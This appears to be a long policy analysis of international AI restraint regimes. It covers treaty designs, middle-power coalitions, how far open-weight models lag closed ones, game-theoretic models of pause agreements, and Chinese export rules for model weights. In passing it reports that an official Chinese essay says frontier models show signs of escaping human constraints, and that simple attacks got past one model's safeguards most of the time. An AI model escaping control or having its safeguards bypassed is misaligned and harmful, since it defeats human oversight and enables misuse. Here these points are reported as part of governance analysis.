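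The legal case for Protective Actions is weaker than Article XII implies. The article relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend this right to attacks that are about to happen, but a company training a model may not intend to attack anyone. The promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression would cover only members, because a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but even if the United States and China agreed, a resolution would need nine votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France.

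The draft also provides little protection against abuse by its two leading members, the United States and China. Any party may decide for itself that the evidence justifies action, and review comes only after it has acted. Since the Executive Council acts by consensus, either country could apparently block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. A third state might reasonably want a seat on the council before accepting this arrangement.

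Scher and colleagues reply that governments already use force when they believe their survival is at stake, and that writing down the conditions for using it would make mistakes and misuse less likely. They argue that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would be willing to act, and that a clear threat would deter most states from testing them. In *The Coalition*, MIRI is less confident about deterrence and expects some powerful actors to pursue superintelligence whatever the risk. The coalition would then have to make the attempt physically impossible.

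The case that two powers are enough thus depends on how strongly they believe in the threat. Scher and colleagues claim only that a coalition "very" concerned about superintelligence could bring in or suppress the remaining developers. Two governments might sign for a milder reason, such as saving money or keeping level with each other, and then refuse to risk a war over a data centre in a third country. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss, or once enough of the public supports regulating AI. Scher and colleagues had already argued that leaders would then need prepared measures that they could negotiate and adopt quickly.

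## The view that a smaller coalition can start first

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to stop anything, so some people ask what other governments could begin without them. One state could limit general AI at home and hope that others copy it. A group of middle powers could put economic pressure on both countries. Or governments could sign a treaty now, with restrictions that begin only when AI becomes dangerous enough. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that "middle power" is a contested term. In debates about AI, it usually means an economically or technologically important country other than the United States and China.

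### National limits adopted alone

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that the United States should ban superintelligence at home, make it policy to prevent it elsewhere, and work with other countries on an agreement that members can verify. The effect of a national ban depends on which state adopts it. An American ban would stop several of the world's leading companies, while a British or Canadian ban would stop very little. Still, more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to and including a ban.

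A state without leading developers can still use access to its market to influence them. The European Union's AI Act bars systems that break its rules from the European market. A company that wants to sell there may find it cheaper to change how it builds all its models than to build a separate one for Europeans. People call this the Brussels effect. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the effect is fading. The EU has delayed enforcement of the act several times, and a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US government to step in. Leicht believes such laws work best the first time, when mid-level officials can write them with little public attention.

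A tool-only law would also burden foreign companies far more than the AI Act does. Tests and paperwork cost a developer a small part of its European revenue, whereas giving up general AI would mean losing its main product everywhere. Most companies would probably leave the market instead. That would keep their online services out of the country, but not open-weight models.

Governments sometimes adopt similar rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists three cases in which lawmakers or officials used training compute to pick out models for extra scrutiny: the AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and a California bill. But California's governor vetoed the bill, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. These rules mainly required reports and precautions, which are much easier to copy than a ban.

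If no other country copies the ban, it holds back only the country that adopted it. If that country were the United States, a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, by MIRI's estimate. Miotti again relies on the countries that do join the ban to penalise anyone who continues the banned work.

### A coalition of middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) explains why a middle power might take on a superpower. The paper predicts that an unrestrained race will end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a trailing power attacks before it loses, or humanity loses control of AI. A middle power that sides with one superpower makes a "Vassal's Wager", betting that its patron will build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then choose to respect a weaker ally.

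The same group, from ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, followed this with a plan for an agreement that could start without either superpower. Its obligations would begin once the members made up a minimum share of world output and population, so no country would have to confront the United States or China almost alone. Members would accept verified limits on their own AI development, for which the plan refers to the verification articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

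The coalition would use trade to put pressure on outsiders. As in MIRI's plan, members would stop selling AI hardware to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider's research crossed set lines, the members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then impose a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off economically. They would decide the penalty for crossing each line in advance and act together, which would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, which raises the same legal problem as the "Protective Actions" in MIRI's draft.

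Proponents of starting with a smaller coalition expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. They hope that one superpower will eventually join because joining would badly weaken the other and leave it isolated. But the first superpower to join would have to stop its own programme while its rival's was still running, so it would need great confidence that the coalition could stop the rival quickly.

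The superpowers can also recruit. In July 2026, China and 28 other states, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, signed an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Membership doesn't prevent a state from joining other coalitions, but several of the large countries a middle-power coalition would want have now signed up to a forum based in Shanghai.

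On this view, diplomacy and trade might be enough to persuade a superpower that refuses to join, if they are used early. Once its leaders believe that superintelligence is within reach, they may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete economic isolation may fail.

### A treaty that waits for a danger condition

In a 2024 article in TIME, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Signatories would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came "too close to loss of control". Companies could keep building general AI until then, and could still build narrow systems afterwards for tasks such as climate modelling or finding medicines. A laboratory could also build something more general if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which is the accepted limit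 for nuclear reactors according to the article. The treaty would therefore create something close to a tool-only regime, but only once the halt began.

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a fuller version in 2025, with more duties from the outset. Public AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine models above it during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited auditors would check developers' security and risk management, and cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computation they used. Other proposals that the paper reviews begin regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Several of them also allow an international laboratory to build models that nobody else may build, an exemption that Scholefield and colleagues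 would not give.

This design asks little of states at first, but Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective. To attract other states, they favour trade and a share in AI's benefits. They cite a proposal under which an international body would certify states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If a superpower refused to join, the other governments could still audit their own developers and collect reports of accidents, but nobody could order a pause where the strongest models were in training.

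The treaty also needs a trigger that governments will accept. A reader complained that the 2024 proposal left the crucial details to the safety institutes, and the reply in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* conceded that others would have to settle when to pause. That is hard to do with current tests. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute's statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that the tests are little better at proving danger. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably won't help anyone make a bioweapon, but one that can might not help either.

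A government could therefore dispute an alarm just when its companies had most to lose by stopping. Righetti suggests deciding beforehand what evidence would convince policymakers and designing tests to provide it, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a bioweapon. If governments agreed on such tests before anyone knew whose model would fail first, they would at least find a later refusal harder to justify.

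### What early institutions could do in a crisis

The best reason to begin without the superpowers is to prepare. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have little time and would need experienced inspectors. The TIME article adds that a technical breakthrough could bring AGI within a few months of training, which is too little time to set up a regulator from scratch.

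Nuclear history partly supports this view. Scholefield and colleagues note that a UN conference approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded its mandate in 1968. The treaty's negotiators could give new duties to an agency that already existed. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the agency from the start, so the case is better evidence for starting with modest duties than for starting without the great powers.

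War on the Rocks draws a different lesson from the 1963 test-ban talks, in which Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side's number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty its government would tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

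A small coalition could produce better estimates of how well AI inspections work. It could require data centres to keep logs, which inspectors would compare with power use. It could also have a test team hide forbidden training runs to see how often inspectors missed them. The United States and China could use the results without joining. But the coalition could not practise on a leading developer that refused to let inspectors in, so some of the hardest problems would remain unsolved.

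Small groups may also agree faster. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of a Lowy Institute article, describes how the Association of Southeast Asian Nations is putting AI provisions into a digital trade agreement. A member that breaks such rules risks losing trade benefits, so the rules have more force than a UN declaration. But a common rule on AI governance is far easier to agree on than a ban on general AI.

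### Early members pay while the leaders continue

The strongest objection is that the first members give up trade and invite retaliation while American and Chinese companies continue as before. Leicht credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what their plan's aim would require, but he calls the plan an "all-in strategy" with no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects. Washington could offer one government better access to AI, or threaten it with tariffs, and leave the others alone.

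Middle powers could also use the same leverage to gain benefits sooner. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan for them to exploit the United States' need for their help to beat China. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that they pool their hold over parts of the supply chain to bargain for access to the best models. Chatham House thinks deliberate alignment with either the United States or China is the most coherent route to national AI for many of them. Every member of a coalition for restraint would keep hearing offers like these.

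Even a non-binding declaration on military AI met resistance in February 2026. Officials from 85 countries discussed it in Spain, and the United States and China declined to sign. About a third of the world's nations then withdrew, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

Supporters of the middle-power plan concede that its first version did not deal with American pressure on individual members. They suggest very heavy penalties for leaving, but they expect the coalition to hold only if its governments believe that superintelligence could destroy them, or could leave the United States or China permanently in charge. A government that believed this would be unlikely to leave in exchange for better market access. The plan therefore depends on governments being convinced as much as MIRI's does, and it requires many more of them to be convinced.

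American opinion might ease the problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But Leicht warns that foreign pressure could undermine this support, because American safety advocates already have to deny that they want to import European regulation.

He also rejects the argument from preparation, since he can't see any US government letting other countries dictate its AI policy. He is probably right about orders from abroad, but a frightened administration could adopt foreign inspection methods as its own. The cost objection is also much weaker against preparation. Inspection trials and shared definitions are inexpensive and give Washington little to retaliate against. An embargo on AI hardware would require the largest sacrifice before anyone knows whether it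 will work.

### A coalition with ASML but no leading developer

A coalition of the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway and Canada would have no frontier AI developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The coalition could withhold new machines, as well as the spare parts and engineers that keep existing ones running.

ASML's customers would suffer first, especially TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. American AI companies would be affected later, when TSMC could not expand. China would lose less because the Dutch government has long refused to license sales of the most advanced machines there. A new embargo would add only older machines and servicing, so the US government would probably see the policy as helping China.

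An embargo also leaves developers with the chips they already have. An American developer might have a million AI chips and expect half a million more each year. If the factories keep running but can't expand, the developer would have two million after two years. If a lack of spare parts halves the factories' output, it would have 1.5 million. Even if production stops, the developer could keep training on its first million.

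The threat would weaken over time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay AI programmes by denying supplies, but expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". An embargo would give them a strong reason to build those supply chains faster.

The Netherlands would lose much of the business of ASML, its most valuable company, and Leicht calls using such leverage "economically suicidal". ASML also depends on the United States, where it makes the light sources for its most advanced machines, so Washington could interrupt production. The US government could also cut the coalition off from American models, as it did to foreigners with Mythos and Fable. The coalition could hardly replace them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American technology companies are expected to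 spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, and concludes that middle powers have no hope of matching this. Members that wanted only tools would miss these models less, but their companies might download Chinese ones.

The coalition could get more from ASML by letting it keep selling. Each sale could require the chipmaker to report where its advanced AI chips go, since Scholefield and colleagues already want governments to monitor such transfers. TSMC would keep its machines, ASML would keep its revenue, and inspectors would have a record of new chips before any treaty required one. Washington might still object to a foreign government holding that record, but it would have much less reason to punish the Dutch for it.

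## How far open models trail, and whether they would keep advancing if the leaders stopped

Any of these coalitions would have only as much time as its competitors need to catch up. The usual measure is the lag between open-weight and closed models, which estimates put at about two to ten months. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people test and when they measure.

### The lag on general tests

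*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

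A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot released its weights. Earlier open models show no steady trend in the lag at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

The research group Epoch AI averages over longer periods. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap, 8 points on its own index, to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months.

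The lag also looks shorter when the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Any developer can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, and the difference suggests that open models gain more from this than closed ones do.

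Another problem is that old tests stop distinguishing between models once most of them score well. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares models on tests from their own period and sets the best result of each period to 100. On that scale, Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7.

### The lag in cybersecurity

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch AI's estimate for October 2026. The best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Two newer closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which lists these scores, warns that some of them come from only a few tests.

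Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Counting from release, as Raschka does, puts the model four or five months behind. The cybersecurity lag is still longer than the general one, but the two headline figures exaggerate the difference. Britain's AI Security Institute also counts from release. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

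In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control, meaning the ability to run any code on the target, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

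Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get them to do. CAISI had similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it was released, but well below the strongest closed American models.

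GLM-5.3 came out about a month after Kimi K3. Zhipu claimed that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, and that it had found 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects. It did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic made a stronger comparison in late September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier but, fearing misuse, had given it only to selected defenders. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

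The House Homeland Security Committee cites this comparison in a report on Chinese AI models in the American economy. The report concludes that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because five months is not much less than six, and GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, below Mythos Preview's 165. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

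The committee has a stronger case on the word "safely". In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Software companies had a few months' warning that such a model was coming, and anyone can now download one.

### What comparisons of public models miss

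Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private. A comparison of models on general sale would have left out Mythos Preview, for example, although it was the strongest model of its time on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners two weeks before releasing it to the public. A company also has to train and test a model before anyone outside can use it, so the closed developers' true lead is longer than any of these figures.

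Chinese developers hold models back too, though apparently for less time. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the weights 11 days later.

A freeze would stop work on private models as well as public ones. Followers would have further to go to match the leaders' private models than to match their public ones. They would also get less help in closing the gap between the two, because they can't query unreleased models.

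### What followers take from the leaders

Whether followers would keep advancing during a freeze depends on how much of their progress comes from the leaders. They can learn from published research, distil the leaders' models, and buy or rent chips designed in the United States.

Published research is the hardest of these to measure. A paper that explains a better training method helps everyone who reads it, and no lag figure separates the progress a follower makes from such papers from the progress it makes with its own ideas. Papers already published would remain available after a freeze, but fewer new ones would appear, especially under a research ban like the one MIRI proposes.

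Chinese developers' use of distillation is disputed. The House committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fake accounts to collect outputs from American models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and three American security agencies have made similar accusations. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 copied other models and credits its own changes to the model's design. Each of them has something to gain from its account, since the American companies compete with the Chinese ones, the committee wants new restrictions, and Moonshot wants credit for original work.

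The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tests. If the American models it learned from usually refused to write exploits, their outputs would have contained few examples. But GLM-5.3 did much better only a month later, so at least one Chinese developer had found another source of examples or another way to teach the subject.

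The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. According to 佘, American companies strengthened their defences against it, and no Chinese developer then released a flagship model for more than two months. Many people took this as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index and which 佘 treats as a counterexample. By Raschka's count, it was 64 days behind the leaders at release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. This is evidence against complete dependence, but it doesn't rule out partial dependence, because Moonshot could have used outputs that it or someone else had collected before the defences improved.

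Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A freeze on training would not change those shares by itself, but a regime could add export controls.

Under a freeze like MIRI's, which leaves existing models running, a follower could keep distilling them for a while wherever it had access. But the usual argument, as 佘 describes it, is that distillation can help a developer catch up with the leaders but not pass them, because it would then have no stronger model to copy.

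### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

The economist Li Gan models these two sources of progress in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which covers everything it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide, slows as the gap narrows, and stops if the follower catches up.

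Suppose the leader halts with a gap of 100 points. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. The follower catches up in 12 months, twice as long as its initial speed of about 16.6 points a month would imply, because diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks. After six months the follower is still 31 points behind and gaining only 7.5 points a month.

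In Gan's general formula, the follower catches up ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months after the leader halts, where G is the gap at that point, a is the follower's own monthly progress and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The more the follower depends on diffusion, the longer catching up takes compared with the original lead. It takes exactly as long as the lead if diffusion supplies none of the follower's progress at the start, and twice as long if diffusion supplies 80%.

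So the follower slows down but still overtakes the leader. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are at the same level and date. A leader could stay ahead indefinitely by devoting about 0.9% of its computing power to improving its models, compared with 50% at full speed. A tool-only regime would forbid even that, so a holdout would eventually overtake the parties to the regime.

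The model also shows which restrictions would delay a follower the most. The follower in the example starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Halving diffusion raises this to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, raises it to 13.3. Better protection against copying could therefore delay the follower more than chip controls, at least during the first year.

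### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Gan then asks how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause. In the example, both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so each side's research capacity doubles every year.

The gap between the two frozen programmes stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close it with. A follower that secretly restarts on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

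Inspections can discourage cheating without being certain to catch it. Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country, an undetected breakout at 3.2 for the cheat, and an open race at 1.0. On the first day, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Many governments would find a 68% chance of successful cheating alarming, and Gan notes that a lower limit would need more monitoring.

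As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of success, so monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's figures, the cost reaches that limit when the time to respond falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
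|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

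Shared safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement less dangerous, and so more valuable, without making a breakout more attractive. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8, because by then the planned 36-month pause is too close to its end for a cheater to catch up before everyone restarts.

These dates illustrate how the model works and do not forecast how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence. For example, they assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, while the paper's own simulation gives 80%. With the simulated risks, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because before month 6.1 a race looks so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to restart it.

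The 12-month catch-up time is also an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, and calculated that both figures hold only if diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Because the 81% is derived from those two figures, it isn't evidence that Chinese developers really depend on the leaders that much.

Current data suggest that cooperation would end sooner than in the main example. China has received about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. Under Gan's assumption about research speed, and with equally productive researchers, China's own research would run at about 37% of the American pace, rather than the main example's 13%. In Gan's variants on either side of 37%, at 27% and 42%, cooperation ends at month 8.0 and month 2.5. The comparison is crude because national totals include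 chips that serve customers and leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The example may also assume too long a lag. If the lag is three months, as Raschka finds, and diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of six months. The example needs 6.9 months, so the agreement could not begin without cheaper monitoring. But a private lead of a few months would restore some of the time. Catch-up may also take longer than Gan assumes, because Bogaart and colleagues find that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months.

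Gan's pause differs from a tool-only regime because it ends on a fixed date and each side deters the other by threatening to resume development. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced stage first. A permanent ban has no end date, but its members could threaten to lift it, as Aguirre suggests the United States might, or rely on sanctions and force, as MIRI's proposal does. A holdout would not need to hide its work, so better inspections would do little for the ban's members, who would depend on how long the holdout takes to catch up.

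### What would settle the dispute

People who expect followers to slow down if the leaders stopped, and people who expect them to keep advancing quickly, disagree about how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders. We can't tell this from the lag, because a follower that copies everything and one that copies nothing could both stay three months behind for years, as long as the leaders kept advancing.

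The two would behave differently if the leaders stopped advancing. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow one developer's scores on private tests through at least two flagship releases, because a single release could still draw on outputs the leaders' models produced before the halt. During that time, the leaders would have to publish nothing stronger and block distillation. In the example with the gap of 100 points, the follower's monthly progress falls by more than half within six months. If a real follower kept its speed over that period and then passed the leaders' best models, including the private ones, its progress had never depended much on theirs.

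## Whether China will go on releasing its strongest weights

A Chinese developer that kept advancing after the leaders stopped would do less damage to a tool-only regime if it didn't release its weights. So far most leading Chinese companies have published theirs, and the government has let them. In October 2026 the government proposed export rules that would give officials a routine way to stop companies from publishing weights.

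### Why Chinese companies publish

A company that sells access to a closed model needs enough chips to serve all its customers, and Chinese companies are short of chips. A published model runs on other people's machines, so open weights could spread Kimi K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of American computing power and was two years behind as a result. By Epoch AI's figures, the share is closer to a seventh, which is still a severe shortage for companies that have to train new models and serve users.

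Open release also brings attention and trust. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open release after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, explained that a company can become known through a free model and then earn money from paid access and partnerships. He said a Chinese company that offered Americans only a closed service would not succeed, because "people just don't accept your API" (an API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that the attention helps start-ups attract investors and staff.

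These motives could fade without any order from Beijing. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted the revenue. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects closed models to become more tempting as training costs rise.

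### Why the government has let them

For the government, open weights partly make up for the chip shortage. Developers around the world improve Chinese models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they hold. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. Some Chinese scholars also hope that open models will bring China influence. Cheung and Wang quote a law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to also accept Chinese technical standards.

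Cheung and Wang also give a security reason. Ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline on secret data only if they have its weights, and then no foreign supplier can cut them off. But a private licence would serve a Chinese ministry just as well as a worldwide release, so this is only a reason to share weights inside China.

A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights does China little harm, because few people have the computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. Webster likewise doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models, since officials already watch the country's networks closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to turn them against open releases.

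A freeze by American companies would change this calculation. Once a Chinese model overtook the frozen American ones, publishing it would give Washington a better model than any it had, and the engineer's reassurance would no longer hold. But if the regime's members banned online AI services from non-parties, open weights would be the main way left for Chinese companies to reach users in those countries. The companies might then have a stronger commercial incentive to publish just as their government became less willing to let them.

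### What Xi and the Party's theory journal have said

On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, attending in person for the first time. He called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". (Chinese officials usually say "open source" when they mean open weights.) He also said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and always under human control, and he asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

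In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) reads Xi's line on open source as a restatement of existing policy, since China's 2023 proposal on global AI governance contained a very similar line. He had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed. Xi also quoted an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes, which Sheehan tentatively reads as a warning that the policy could change with the technology. Webster traces the wording on open source to a 2017 plan that predates large language models, and concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control.

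The phrase "loss of control" is ambiguous too. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials have used it for factory systems that go wrong as well as for AI that escapes human direction. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she isn't sure that he shares the worries of Western safety researchers. That week Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay titled "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans". Arcesati thinks the essay leaned towards a broad idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

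A second Qiushi essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), warned more directly that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay describes the danger that supporters of a tool-only regime want to prevent, so Chinese officials who favour limits can now cite the Party's own journal, although the essay does not commit the government to any limit.

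### Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries published their export proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48; MOFCOM, 2026), on 16 October 2026. Part of it is a draft addition to the list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November, and it isn't clear whether the ministries have since adopted the draft.

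The other part took effect at once. Until the final list is in force, a company must register before it transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. This also applies to exports that were already under way. The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The announcement requires registration but does not mention approval. These reporting requirements suit a sale to one buyer better than an open release, which has no known recipient.

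Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the draft on 22 October. It listed three numerical tests for large models:

- more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation
- more than two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights)
- performance among the ten best models in the world.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the tests as alternatives, so a model that met any one would need a licence. The computation threshold is a tenth of Aguirre's proposed cap and a hundred times MIRI's.

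The draft would also require a licence for a model of any size if its developer had trained it on what Chinese law calls "important data". It would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category. Capable agents would need a licence too, and those built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure could not be exported.

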